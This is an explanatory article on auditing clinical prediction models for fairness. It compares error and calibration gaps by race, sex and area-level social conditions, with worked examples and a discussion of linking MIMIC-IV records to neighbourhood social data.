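# Auditing clinical prediction models by race, sex and social conditions to find the causes of disparities

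## What the audit compares and what it tries to explain

A fairness audit of a clinical prediction model checks whether the model is wrong more often for some groups of patients than for others. Auditors usually compare patients by race, sex and age. Some also compare them by income, insurance or neighbourhood, because they can't tell what caused a gap between Black and white patients from its size alone.

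A hospital might use a model to flag patients likely to be readmitted within 30 days, so that a nurse can follow them up. When staff compare the flags with actual readmissions, they might find more false alarms among Black patients than among white patients. *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction* (Yang, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern among intensive care patients in Boston. The cause could be race itself, poverty, poor records or the model, and the repair depends on which it is. A hospital can refit a badly fitted model, but refitting does little for a patient who misses appointments because they have no car. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, refitting may even do harm, because the new version will fit the same errors more closely.

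### The models and the groups

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a condition or will have a later event such as death or readmission. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, call models of present disease diagnostic and models of future disease prognostic. They study UTICalc, which estimates the probability of a urinary tract infection in feverish children under two. If the estimate reaches a threshold of 2%, the calculator recommends that doctors collect urine through a catheter. In 2025, 70% of US hospitals used AI to predict the health trajectories or risks of their inpatients, according to Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

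Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, and auditors judge the model against the same label. The label may differ from the patient's true state. For instance, a patient who is readmitted to a different hospital may be recorded as never readmitted.

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is legally or ethically suspect. In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) define race as a social construct based on perceived physical differences that contains no biological information. They treat genetic ancestry as a separate, biological variable. They also class sex as biological but warn that a recorded sex variable often also reflects the effects of gender.

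Social determinants of health (SDOH) are the conditions in which people live, learn, work and age that affect their health. Healthy People 2030, a US government programme of health objectives, groups them into five domains:

- economic stability
- education access and quality
- health care access and quality
- neighbourhood and built environment
- social and community context

*Social Determinants of Health*, a page from the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, includes racism and discrimination among its examples, along with housing, income, polluted air and language skills. A page with the same title from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also lists racism among the wider forces that shape daily life. Race and social determinants therefore overlap under both definitions, and an auditor who treats them as separate, competing explanations makes a distinction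 that neither agency does.

### Outcome gaps and error gaps

An outcome gap is a difference between groups in what happens to patients. For example, *Mediators of Racial Inequities in Non‐Small Cell Lung Cancer Care* (Hamid, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among 69,130 Americans aged 67 or older, 29.2% of Black patients and 36.1% of white patients lived for two years after diagnosis. This comparison doesn't involve a prediction model. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often or how badly a model is wrong, so measuring it requires both predictions and outcomes.

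A survival gap and an error gap can each exist without the other. A model that correctly predicted every one of those deaths would have no error gap, but its predictions would reproduce the 6.9-point survival gap. If a clinic then reserved a scarce treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, the accurate model would help widen that gap. For this reason, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that fairness depends on how a policy that uses the model affects patients, and not on the model alone. An error gap can also exist without a survival gap, as when two groups die at the same rate but the model makes more errors for the group whose charts contain less information.

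Narrowing an error gap may also leave outcomes much as they were. The 2018 version of UTICalc used race as an input, and the 2022 version replaced it with the child's history of infection and the duration of the fever. Anderson and colleagues found that the revision significantly narrowed the difference between Black and nonblack children in the share of infections caught. They then compared both versions using a decision tree, which weights each possible result for the child by its probability and by a utility derived from the costs of care. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a catheter recommendation and 7 lost one; of 180 nonblack children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one. Expected utility averaged about 0.95 under both versions, and the racial gap in it went from 0.015 to 0.007, a change that was not statistically significant.

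This evidence is weaker than it may sound because the estimated gap roughly halved, the comparison of recommendations covers fewer than 300 children, and the utilities come from a simplified model of care rather than from following the children. But it is enough reason for an auditor not to interpret a narrower error gap as better health.

### Error rates and calibration in 200 patients

Almost every audit uses three measures. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flags. The false-negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model misses. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the patients it gives a 60% risk will have the outcome.

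In the invented figures below, a model predicts that each patient has either a 60% or a 10% risk of readmission, and the hospital flags everyone at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and readmitted | 30 | 12 |
| Flagged, not readmitted | 20 | 8 |
| Not flagged, readmitted | 5 | 8 |
| Not flagged, not readmitted | 45 | 72 |
| Outcome rate | 35% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 65 = 31% | 8 of 80 = 10% |
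| False-negative rate | 5 of 35 = 14% | 8 of 20 = 40% |
| Readmitted among those at 60% risk | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
| Readmitted among those at 10% risk | 5 of 50 = 10% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and a flag means the same thing in both. But the false-positive rate is three times as high in group A, and the model misses 40% of the readmissions in group B. Readers could take the table as proof either that the model over-flags group A or that it under-flags group B.

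Both differences follow from the outcome rates. Write *p* for a group's outcome rate, *V* for the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, FPR for the false-positive rate and FNR for the false-negative rate. Per patient in the group, there are *p*(1 − FNR) correct flags and (1 − *p*)FPR false ones, and the ratio of false to correct flags has to equal (1 − *V*)/*V*. Rearranging gives

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *V*) / *V*] × (1 − FNR)

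The false-positive rate is 0.35/0.65 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.86, or 0.31, for group A and 0.20/0.80 × 0.4/0.6 × 0.60, or 0.10, for group B. If two groups have the same *V* and the same false-negative rate but different outcome rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless everyone the model flags has the outcome or the model flags no one who has it.

Suppose the hospital still wants equal false-negative rates. To catch more of group B's readmissions, it would have to flag patients at 10% risk. Flagging 50 of those 80 patients would catch about 5 more readmissions and lower the false-negative rate to 15%, close to group A's. It would also add 45 false alarms and raise group B's false-positive rate from 10% to 66%. Flagged patients would then have a 60% chance of readmission in group A and a 24% chance in group B.

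Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates across groups, and therefore equal false-negative rates. Equalized odds also requires equal false-positive rates. Predictive parity requires an equal *V*, and demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Rountree and colleagues note that many of these criteria are incompatible in practice, so auditors have to choose among them case by case.

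Pfohl and colleagues go further and conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness wherever the data reflect real disparities. They assume the best possible predictor, so the gaps they derive are not due to a poor model. Which measures are equal across groups depends on how the groups differ. In what they call covariate shift, patients with the same chart have the same risk in every group, and only the mix of charts differs. The best model is then calibrated in every group but generally has unequal error rates, as in the table. In label shift, the disease is more common in one group but appears in charts the same way in every group. A model that does not use group membership then has equal error rates but is not calibrated in every group. For example, if a test catches 75% of sick patients and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones, 71% of its flags are correct in a group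 where 40 in 100 patients are sick, and 48% are correct where 20 in 100 are.

### Race, racism and the paths to illness

An audit that traces an error gap back to unequal outcome rates still has to ask where those rates came from. A causal diagram helps here. It sets out assumptions about causes as arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. For the hospital's readmission model, a simple version has three chains:

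- race, as a category by which society sorts and treats people → income, housing, insurance and access to care → illness → readmission
- race, in the same sense → discrimination and the stress it causes → illness → readmission
- illness and care received → medical records → the model's inputs and label → its predictions

In the causal diagram, the arrows from race represent the effects of racism. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* (Nuru-Jeter, Michaels and colleagues, 2018) describes how discrimination in wages, housing, lending and schooling produces racial differences in socioeconomic position, which then produce differences in health. Racism also harms health in ways that don't depend on socioeconomic position, such as by causing chronic stress.

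Income, housing and care are therefore mediators in the diagram, meaning that group membership affects the outcome through them. Hamid and colleagues treat them this way. In their lung cancer data, 37.3% of Black patients qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 13.6% of white patients. The researchers attribute 25% of the racial gap in two-year survival to this difference, assuming they omitted no confounder or other mediator. That assumption is strong, and the true share could be higher or lower. It would be a mistake to subtract this share from the effect of racism, because poverty is one of the ways racism affects patients.

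A confounder is a cause of both the outcome and group membership or its correlates. The same social measure can be a confounder or a mediator depending on its timing. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues explain that a family's socioeconomic position at a child's birth may be a confounder, because earlier history shaped it, whereas the child's own position in adulthood is more plausibly a mediator. Adjusting for a confounder removes a distortion from the comparison, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect under study and leaves only the part that operates through other routes.

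A "race effect" that remains after adjustment includes every social difference the researchers failed to measure. Black and white families with equal incomes often differ greatly in wealth, for example, and equal years of schooling can hide large differences in school quality. Nuru-Jeter and colleagues criticise the habit of attributing the remaining effect to genetics. They describe a study of two neighbouring census tracts in Baltimore where Black and white residents had similar incomes and lived in the same conditions. The researchers found no racial disparities in health there, because both groups had high rates of illness. That result comes from one small area and is not conclusive. Another study, of people earning $175,000 or more, still found worse health among African Americans, which suggests that something besides income contributes.

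Researchers disagree about whether race itself can be a cause, partly because they define "cause" differently. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, many hold that a cause must be something one could in principle change, and nobody can assign a person a different race. Others reject that requirement. Both groups can study narrower questions, such as whether clinicians diagnose a fictitious patient differently when the researcher changes only the stated race. If an auditor suspects "race itself", it helps to specify which actions, and by whom, are thought to cause the harm.

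The diagram also shows how a social condition can turn into an error gap. Suppose two patients have identical charts, but one has unstable housing and a 30% risk of readmission, while the other has stable housing and a 20% risk. Suppose also that 40% of Black patients and 10% of white patients have unstable housing. Among patients with this chart, the average risk is then 24% for Black patients and 21% for white patients. A model fitted to equal numbers of Black and white patients, with no information on housing or race, will predict 22.5% for everyone with this chart. It will underestimate the average risk for Black patients and overestimate it for white patients, even though the groups don't differ biologically and the model was fitted correctly. Adding race to the model would correct the averages, but it would still give the wrong risk to Black patients with stable housing and white patients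 with unstable housing.

The last complication is selection, the process that determines which patients enter the data. Two variables can be correlated even if neither causes the other. *Relative impact of genetic ancestry and neighborhood socioeconomic status on all-cause mortality* explains that this happens when they share a cause, or when researchers select or adjust on an effect they share. Admission to intensive care, for example, is an effect of both insurance and severity of illness. If insured patients are admitted when moderately ill and uninsured patients only when gravely ill, lack of insurance will be correlated with severe illness inside the unit even if it is not in the surrounding city.

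How much this matters depends on what drives the selection. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model for the selected patients is also the best model for the whole population if selection depends only on the model's inputs. If selection depends on the outcome together with the inputs or group membership, the model may be well calibrated among the selected patients and wrong for everyone else. No test on the selected patients alone can detect this, so the auditor has to know, or assume, how patients got into the data.

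### How often anyone checks

Published audits are rare even in their simplest form. In November 2023 Rountree and colleagues searched for highly cited papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None of the 45 papers they kept, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19, evaluated a fairness metric. Their definition was fairly strict and excluded comparisons of overall accuracy between the sexes or between racial groups, which some of the papers made. They later searched without the citation threshold and found five papers on new models that made fairness metrics central, including models of pre-eclampsia and postpartum depression. Limited data partly explain why audits are rare. Of the 45 papers, 24 had data on race or ethnicity, and 16 of those did not explain how the researchers had measured or interpreted it. Fourteen of the 24 were on cardiovascular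 disease, and in 13 of these a single group made up more than half of the participants.

A newer review found only slightly better results, even with a looser standard. Zaidi, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, reviewed 121 studies published up to February 2026. Eight met the standard by reporting a model's performance separately by race, sex, age or socioeconomic status. Another eight discussed disparities without breaking down performance, and 105 did neither.

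Hospitals give a more favourable account of their own practice. The American Hospital Association surveyed them in 2024, and ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, analysed the results. Among hospitals with predictive AI, 74% reported checking at least some of their models for bias, and 57% reported checking all or most. A further 21% did not know. One person answered for each hospital, and a "check for bias" could be anything from a full comparison of error rates to a quick look at the vendor's documents.

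## Choosing and linking data on race and social conditions

To compare patients by race and by social conditions, an auditor needs data on both for every patient. Hospital records usually include race, though it is sometimes wrong, but they usually don't include income, housing or transport. The auditor then has to rely on the patients who answered a questionnaire, or infer each patient's circumstances from their address. If a model errs more often for people from poor postcodes, the people it fails may not be poor themselves.

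### Sources of social data

| Source | What it measures | Who is missing | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening questionnaire | The patient's own report of problems such as hunger or unstable housing | Patients whom staff didn't ask, or who declined | The day of the answer |
| Billing codes for social needs | A need that someone at the hospital chose to code | Most patients with needs, because few providers use the codes | The date of the visit |
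| Clinical notes | Whatever the clinician wrote about home, work and habits | Patients whose clinicians didn't ask or didn't write it down | The date of the note, though staff may copy old text forward |
| Insurance type | Who pays for the admission | Few patients, but the categories are coarse | Each admission |
| Area Deprivation Index (ADI) | Income, education, employment and housing in a small census area | Patients without a usable address | Five-year averages from a census survey |
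| Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) | Socioeconomic status, household make-up and disability, minority status and language, and housing and transport, by census tract or county | Patients without a usable address | A new edition about every two years |
| County Health Rankings | Health behaviours, clinical care, social and economic factors, and physical environment, by county | Patients without a usable address, and all differences within a county | Yearly |

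Questionnaires come closest to describing a patient's actual situation, but clinics use them unevenly. *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data* (Cottrell, Hendricks and colleagues, 2020) studied OCHIN, a US network of 645 community clinics whose patients mostly have public insurance or none. OCHIN offered its clinics questions on seven topics, including food, housing and money, and each clinic decided which patients to ask and which questions to use. Out of more than 4.9 million people with records in the network, the study included 36,578 patients from 275 clinics. Of the patients studied, 88% had an answer on housing, 67% on food and only 39% on money. Half of those who answered the money question reported strain, compared with 12% for housing. The researchers counted a patient as free of social risk if no recorded answer showed a risk, so many of the "no risk"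 patients had never answered the money question, the one most likely to reveal a risk.

Other settings have the same problem. *Social Risk at Individual vs Neighborhood Levels and Health Care Use* reports that health systems have not widely adopted systematic screening, and that many clinicians and front-line staff struggle to carry it out. In All of Us, a national research cohort that Yang and colleagues used alongside their Boston data, fewer than 15% of participants completed the social survey, and each answered only once.

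US hospitals can also record social needs with billing codes (Z codes), but Yang and colleagues note that providers have not used them widely. An auditor can therefore conclude almost nothing from a missing code. Differences between patients with and without these codes may mostly reflect differences between clinicians who use them and those who don't.

Clinical notes hold more detail, and researchers now use software to extract it. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, did this for 6,207 patients with heart failure in Florida, covering nine topics such as education, financial constraint and living conditions. They had no accuracy figures for each topic, so they treat the results as indicators that have not been checked by hand. Razzano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants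 of Health*, reviewed 17 studies of such tools in low-income populations and found that researchers rarely tested them on outside data. One team that did, at Kaiser Permanente in Northern California, predicted self-reported trouble with food, money or housing from health records with an AUC of 0.68, which means the model ranked a patient with such trouble above a patient without it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such software may soon be easier to check, because Gu, He and Yang (2026) have published *MIMIC-III-Ext-SBDH*, a dataset annotated for social and behavioural details.

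Poorer patients' records may also contain less information to search. In a study of childhood asthma that Razzano summarises, 41% of children of lower socioeconomic status had missing records, compared with 24% of their better-off peers.

Insurance type is available for almost everyone, but it is an imprecise measure of income. Medicare covers nearly all Americans over 65, rich or poor, so among intensive care patients it reflects age at least as much as income. Medicaid is more informative because it has an income test.

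Area-level measures are easy to obtain because they require only an address. The records system Epic calculates the Social Vulnerability Index (SVI) for each patient automatically, according to *Validation of the Jefferson health-related social needs screener*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the index to help communities prepare for natural hazards, and one of its four themes is minority status and language. An auditor who compares Black and white patients within the same SVI band has therefore partly matched them on the racial mix of their neighbourhoods. A county that ranks badly in County Health Rankings isn't necessarily poor, because the rankings attribute 40% of long-term health to social and economic factors, 30% to behaviour, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment.

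### How well area measures match patients' answers

Cottrell and colleagues tested whether a patient's neighbourhood is a good indicator of whether the patient has trouble with food, housing or money. They used the Social Deprivation Index, which combines seven census figures, such as the share of people in poverty and the share of households without a car. They called a census tract, an area of about 4,000 people, deprived if it ranked in the worst quarter nationally. The index agreed with patients' own reports for 48% of patients. Of the 10,858 people who reported such trouble, 40% lived outside the deprived tracts, while 57% of the 25,719 who reported none lived inside them.

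This is barely better than the 47% agreement expected by chance, given how many patients lived in deprived tracts and how many reported social problems. An auditor who assumed that nobody had a social problem would have been right for 70% of patients. The share of patients reporting a problem was 23% in the least deprived quarter of tracts and 31% in the most deprived.

The setting probably makes the index look worse than it would in the general population. Community clinics attract poor patients, so someone from a wealthy tract who attends one is more likely to be poor than their neighbours are. The missing answers about money will also have hidden some real problems. But *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* reports a similar result in a much larger dataset, of 1,330,201 patients seen in 2021. Three area indices, including the ADI, differed little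 between patients who reported social risks and those who didn't, but varied by race, ethnicity and language. An auditor who uses such an index to separate poverty from race may therefore measure residential segregation instead. Misclassifying poverty also usually makes a social gap look smaller than it is.

The choice of deprivation index also affects which neighbourhoods are classed as poor. *Comparison of two area-level socioeconomic deprivation indices* examined the ADI and SVI across US census tracts and found a correlation of 0.51. The two indices placed 44.4% of tracts within one decile of each other and 6.3% at least six deciles apart. Much of the severe disagreement came from housing costs. High rents, mortgages and home values count as signs of advantage in the ADI, so a poor neighbourhood in an expensive city can appear well off. Nearly a fifth of the tracts with severe disagreement,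 or about 1% of all tracts, had a high SVI and a low ADI. For a hospital in an expensive city, these tracts could include many of the patients it is most important for an audit to find. Yang and colleagues left the ADI out of their dataset for Boston, one such city, for a different reason. They wanted frequently updated sources that covered all five social domains.

In *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality*, Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues (2025) compared eight area measures with individual socioeconomic measures in more than 2.8 million patients, and found that the ADI predicted health and mortality most consistently across subgroups. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, since home values could help predict who will die without identifying which patients can't afford food. An auditor can reasonably use the ADI to check whether a model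 does worse in deprived neighbourhoods, at least where housing isn't unusually expensive. Checking whether it does worse for patients without a car requires asking patients whether they have one.

### Linking MIMIC-IV to social data

Researchers often audit models on MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024, *MIMIC-IV*). It includes insurance type, now in six categories, but not income, education or housing. The clinical notes don't make up for this, because the database's creators removed the "Social History" section to protect patients' identities (Barlas, 2025, *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*).

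For the same reason, the creators removed identifiers and shifted each patient's dates by a random amount, so that every admission appears to take place between 2100 and 2200. Users can place a patient only within a band of about three years, such as 2011 to 2013. Nor can they attach neighbourhood data themselves, because the public files contain no postcodes. Yang and colleagues, two of whom also helped create MIMIC-IV, made the link from the original postcodes and called the result MIMIC-IV-SDOH. They worked in three steps:

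1. They gathered the editions of three public databases released between 2008 and 2020 and sorted the variables into the five Healthy People domains. County Health Rankings supplied 163 variables, the SVI 160, and the Social Determinants of Health Database of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) 1,327.
2. They matched each patient's postcode to a county, using a table from the US housing department, and kept only patients with Massachusetts postcodes that appeared in the table.
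3. They attached the social data from the year closest to the patient's admission.

The second step is complicated because US postcodes follow mail delivery routes rather than county lines, so one postcode can lie in several counties. The housing department's crosswalk table has a row for each overlap between a postcode and a county, which gives the share of the postcode's homes that are in that county. Yang and colleagues treat this share as the probability that the patient lives there.

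Suppose a postcode has 1,000 homes, 800 in county A and 200 in county B, and that 6% of people in A and 11% in B have no health insurance. A researcher could use that probability in at least three ways:

- Give every patient the weighted average, 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 11% = 7%, which is not the rate in either county.
- Assign everyone to county A, which would be right for about 80% of patients and wrong for everyone who lives in B.
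- Assign each patient at random with those probabilities, which would be right for 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%.

Yang and colleagues don't say which method they used. All three methods also assume that each county's share of the patients matches its share of the homes, which would be wrong if, for example, the part in county B contained a large nursing home.

The third step adds timing error. Yang and colleagues list SVI editions for 2008, 2014, 2016 and 2018, so for someone admitted in 2011, the nearest edition was three years earlier or later.

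Linking also changes who is in the data, because it drops patients who travelled from other states. Even before linking, the hospital's patients were unusual. Barlas, drawing on a national hospital ranking, reports that Beth Israel Deaconess treats fewer low-income and uninsured patients than other hospitals, and that various non-white groups' shares of its patients are 45% to 75% below their shares of the surrounding community. A gap between social groups at this hospital may therefore differ from the gap a few miles away.

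### Counties or census tracts

Massachusetts has only 14 counties, and a county-level measure gives everyone in a county the same value in a given year, so there are at most 14 values to divide into quartiles. A Boston hospital draws most heavily on the nearest counties, so one large county could fill an entire quartile. The "lowest-income quartile" would then mainly reflect which counties patients live in, and a difference in model errors between quartiles could come from anything else that distinguishes those counties, such as their distance from the hospital. This is an inference from the number of counties, and Yang and colleagues do not discuss it.

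Their documentation gives conflicting evidence on whether it applies. The main text states that they used only county-level data, to reduce the risk of identifying patients, and a summary table lists all three databases as county-level. But the quartile boundaries in their appendix don't look like county figures. Median household income runs from $10,446 to $250,001, and the share of households receiving food stamps from 0% to 78%. No Massachusetts county has a median income near $10,000, and the census survey enters 250,001 when an area's median is above $250,000. In *Looking Beyond What You See*, Moukheiber, Mahindre and colleagues (2023) used the same linked data to audit a model that reads chest X-rays, and described their income measure as tract-level.

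Yang and colleagues therefore probably used tract-level income quartiles, in which case the 14-county objection doesn't apply. But many postcodes contain several tracts, and a postcode alone isn't enough to tell which one a patient lives in. The extreme values in the appendix suggest that patients were assigned figures from single tracts, since averaging over several would usually have pulled such values towards the middle. If so, some patients were assigned the income of a neighbourhood they don't live in.

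The county objection does apply to the insurance measure that Moukheiber and colleagues used. They divided patients into "high" and "low" insurance groups by the estimated share of people under 65 in each patient's county who had no insurance. Any cutoff would put all patients from the same county in the same group, so a well-insured patient in a county with many uninsured residents would count as "low". The measure also leaves out people over 65, who make up much of the intensive care population. The audit therefore doesn't compare insured patients with uninsured ones.

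Adding more county-level variables does not help a model distinguish between patients from the same county. Yeh and colleagues gave their heart failure models 968 predictors describing the patient's county, but two patients from the same county have identical values on all of them. They also used a single snapshot from 2019 for patients admitted between 2016 and 2022. Before dividing any area measure into quartiles, an auditor should count its distinct values and how many patients share each one.

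### Race and ethnicity records

Race is often missing from patients' health records and sometimes recorded incorrectly. *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information* compared health records with Census Bureau records for about 5.9 million patients, and its main figures appear to refer to race and ethnicity. The two records agreed for 74% of patients and disagreed for 6%, and the health record had no entry for 19%. Among patients with an entry, about 8% had one that conflicted with the Census Bureau record.

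Among patients with an entry, the records conflicted for 6.4% of those in the least vulnerable quarter of areas on the SVI and 12.2% of those in the most vulnerable quarter. They conflicted for 13.3% of children and 5.1% of people aged 65 or over. An auditor comparing racial groups within poor neighbourhoods will therefore be using the least reliable race labels. Some of the conflicts may not be hospital errors, since people can describe themselves differently on different forms and a parent may answer for a child. Even so, the auditor can't assume that mislabelled patients are a random sample.

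Data on race and ethnicity are often missing. In the community clinics that Cottrell and colleagues studied, race was missing or unknown for 11.4% of patients and ethnicity for 7.8%. Dropping these patients changes the population under study, so it is safer to report them as a separate group.

MIMIC-IV records race but provides little information about how it was determined. Barlas found that the documentation labels the same field "ethnicity" in one place and "race" in another, and describes it only as demographic information that may change from stay to stay. It doesn't explain whether patients chose the category or a clerk guessed it from their appearance. An auditor has to decide how to handle a patient who is recorded as Black on one admission and white on the next, and the choice could move people between groups. The documentation also defines sex as genotypical sex, although the hospital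 almost certainly didn't test every patient's chromosomes.

Some published audits report patient groups whose sizes don't add up. Yeh and colleagues describe their patients as 53.26% non-Hispanic white, 40.12% non-Hispanic Black and 26.36% Hispanic, with another 6% in other or unknown groups. These groups shouldn't overlap, but the shares add up to 126%. Moukheiber and colleagues reduced race to white and non-white and crossed it with their two social measures. The resulting eight groups add up to 156,497 samples, but the paper gives a total of 193,730. Readers therefore can't tell which patients the reported error rates describe, although neither discrepancy proves that the rates are wrong.

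### What remained available in late 2026

Federal agencies have recently stopped requiring much of the screening that would have given auditors patients' own answers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had adopted measures of how many patients hospitals screened for social needs and how many of those screened positive. Quality Reporting Center's *Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program* (2026) lists both as removed from inpatient reporting, starting with the 2024 reporting period. According to the American Society of Hematology, CMS cited cost. ICD10monitor's *CMS removes SDoH reporting in OPPS CY 26 Final rule* reports that CMS then dropped the same two measures for outpatient departments, rural emergency hospitals and ambulatory surgical centres. CMS also cut four social items from the patient assessments that skilled nursing facilities submit, according to the American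 Hospital Association (AHA).

Hospitals may still screen patients, and states, insurers or accrediting bodies may still require them to. But without a common federal measure, hospitals have less reason to ask everyone the same questions. An auditor working in late 2026 should find out which patients a hospital asked, and in which years, before treating its screening data as representative of its patients.

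Area-level data are more readily available, at least for past years. AHRQ's database, the largest component of MIMIC-IV-SDOH, is available from the openICPSR archive with files by county, postcode and census tract. The DataLumos archive holds an older test version, AHRQ (2025), with a warning not to combine it with the updated one because the two may name and construct variables differently. Researchers at the drug company Genentech rebuilt the SVI for postcodes and counties for each year from 2016 to 2022 in *Validating the Social Vulnerability Index for alternative geographies in the United States* (2025). An auditor who knows patients' postcodes could use the postcode version and skip the crosswalk to counties. However, archived files don't gain new years of data, so for patients admitted in 2025 or 2026, the social data may describe their neighbourhoods as they were several years earlier.

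## Measuring error gaps by race and by social condition side by side

Once every patient has a recorded race and some social measures, an auditor can run the simplest kind of audit, which leaves the model unchanged and applies one threshold to everyone. Using patients kept out of training, the auditor calculates a separate error rate for each racial group, sex, income band and so on. Each rate needs a confidence interval, because a group of 40 patients can easily have a high error rate by luck. Researchers usually calculate the interval by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample from the test patients, allowing repeats, and recompute the error rate. They do this about 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

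Error gaps are easy to calculate, but it is harder to decide which type of error to compare, and that choice can change which group appears to fare worse.

### Which error to compare

Which error to measure depends on what the hospital does with the prediction. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, work through three cases by asking who reads the score, what they do next and whom each kind of mistake hurts. For readmission, they choose the false-negative rate, because a missed patient goes home without extra support, while a false alarm mostly takes up staff time. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they also choose the false-negative rate, but measure it at a fixed rate of alarms. Missed cases matter because, in septic shock, each further hour without effective antibiotics is associated with a drop in survival of about 7.6%. The alarm rate is fixed because nurses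 who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them.

For death in hospital they choose calibration, since doctors and families use the probability itself when they discuss how aggressively to treat. An average calibration error can hide much larger errors in some probability bands. In Roy and colleagues' simulated patients, the worst of ten bands was off by 0.34 on average, about five times the average error. Some of that is probably noise from bands with few patients, but a doctor who reads a score in such a band can't tell whether it is badly off.

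False-positive and false-negative rates also depend on the threshold, which researchers often choose without a clinical reason. In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) collected 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers and found that 33 of the metrics need a threshold. They prefer comparing each group's AUC and calibration plot. They accept true-positive and false-positive rates if auditors report both, but advise against equalized odds because it merges the two rates into one result.

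Only one of the 63 metrics measures whether the model's flags do a group more good than harm. This is subgroup net benefit, which counts the correct flags and subtracts the false ones at a discount:

net benefit = *p*(1 − FNR) − (1 − *p*) × FPR × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the threshold. A hospital that flags patients from a 20% risk upwards has *w* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so it treats one caught readmission as worth four false alarms. The invented hospital in the first section made 30 correct and 20 false flags per 100 patients in group A, for a net benefit of 30 − 20 × 0.25 = 25. Group B's net benefit was 12 − 8 × 0.25 = 10, lower mainly because fewer of those patients were readmitted. If the hospital flagged 50 more of every 100 patients in group B to even out the false-negative rates, that group's net benefit would fall to 17 − 53 × 0.25, or about 4, making the model less useful to group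 B by the hospital's own weighting of readmissions and false alarms.

Matos and colleagues recommend net benefit where there is a clear clinical case for it, but say it needs more testing. Anderson and colleagues object that net benefit just adds up gains and losses, so it can't represent the preferences of a family that would accept a worse average result to avoid a small chance of disaster.

### Adding social data to intensive care models

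Audits that sort intensive care patients by neighbourhood conditions as well as by race began with a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues. The researchers tested whether social data improve predictions and then, separately, used the same data to group patients for an audit.

For the first part, they used the records of 42,665 adults in the Boston data who had been in hospital for at least three days. These records were linked to area-level social measures. They predicted death in hospital, unplanned readmission within 30 days, and death within a year. For each outcome, they trained models on 15 sets of inputs. Three sets contained only social data, one from each of their three databases. The other 12 paired each of three clinical inputs (structured records, clinical notes, or both) with either no social data or one of the three databases. They trained three types of model on 70% of the data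 and tested them on the rest, with no patient in both the training and test data.

Social data alone predicted poorly, with an average AUC below 0.60 for every outcome. Adding social data to the records and notes hardly changed AUC, but it changed the errors. The table shows the two clearest cases, at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Death in hospital, clinical data only | Death in hospital, with County Health Rankings | Readmission, clinical data only | Readmission, with Social Vulnerability Index |
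|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Calibration error | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| False-positive rate | 9% | 4% | 35% | 27% |
| False-negative rate | 39% | 53% | 35% | 43% |

The model with social data had a much lower calibration error for deaths than the model without it (0.03 against 0.11), but it missed more than half of the deaths, up from 39%. The AUC was unchanged, so the two models ranked patients about equally well, and the other differences are roughly what would appear if the model with social data had simply given most patients lower scores. Yang and colleagues also ran a separate random search for the best settings for each set of inputs, and different settings can shift scores in this way. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the social data added any new information about patients' risk.

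Only 6% of these patients were readmitted, so a calibration error of 0.39 implies that the predicted risks averaged about 45%. A score of 0.5 therefore meant far less than a 50% chance of readmission. Among 100 such patients, the model without social data would flag about 4 of the 6 who return and 33 of the 94 who don't at a threshold of 0.5, so only about one flag in nine would be correct. Yang and colleagues say they used this threshold for demonstration, and a hospital would be unlikely to adopt it for scores like these.

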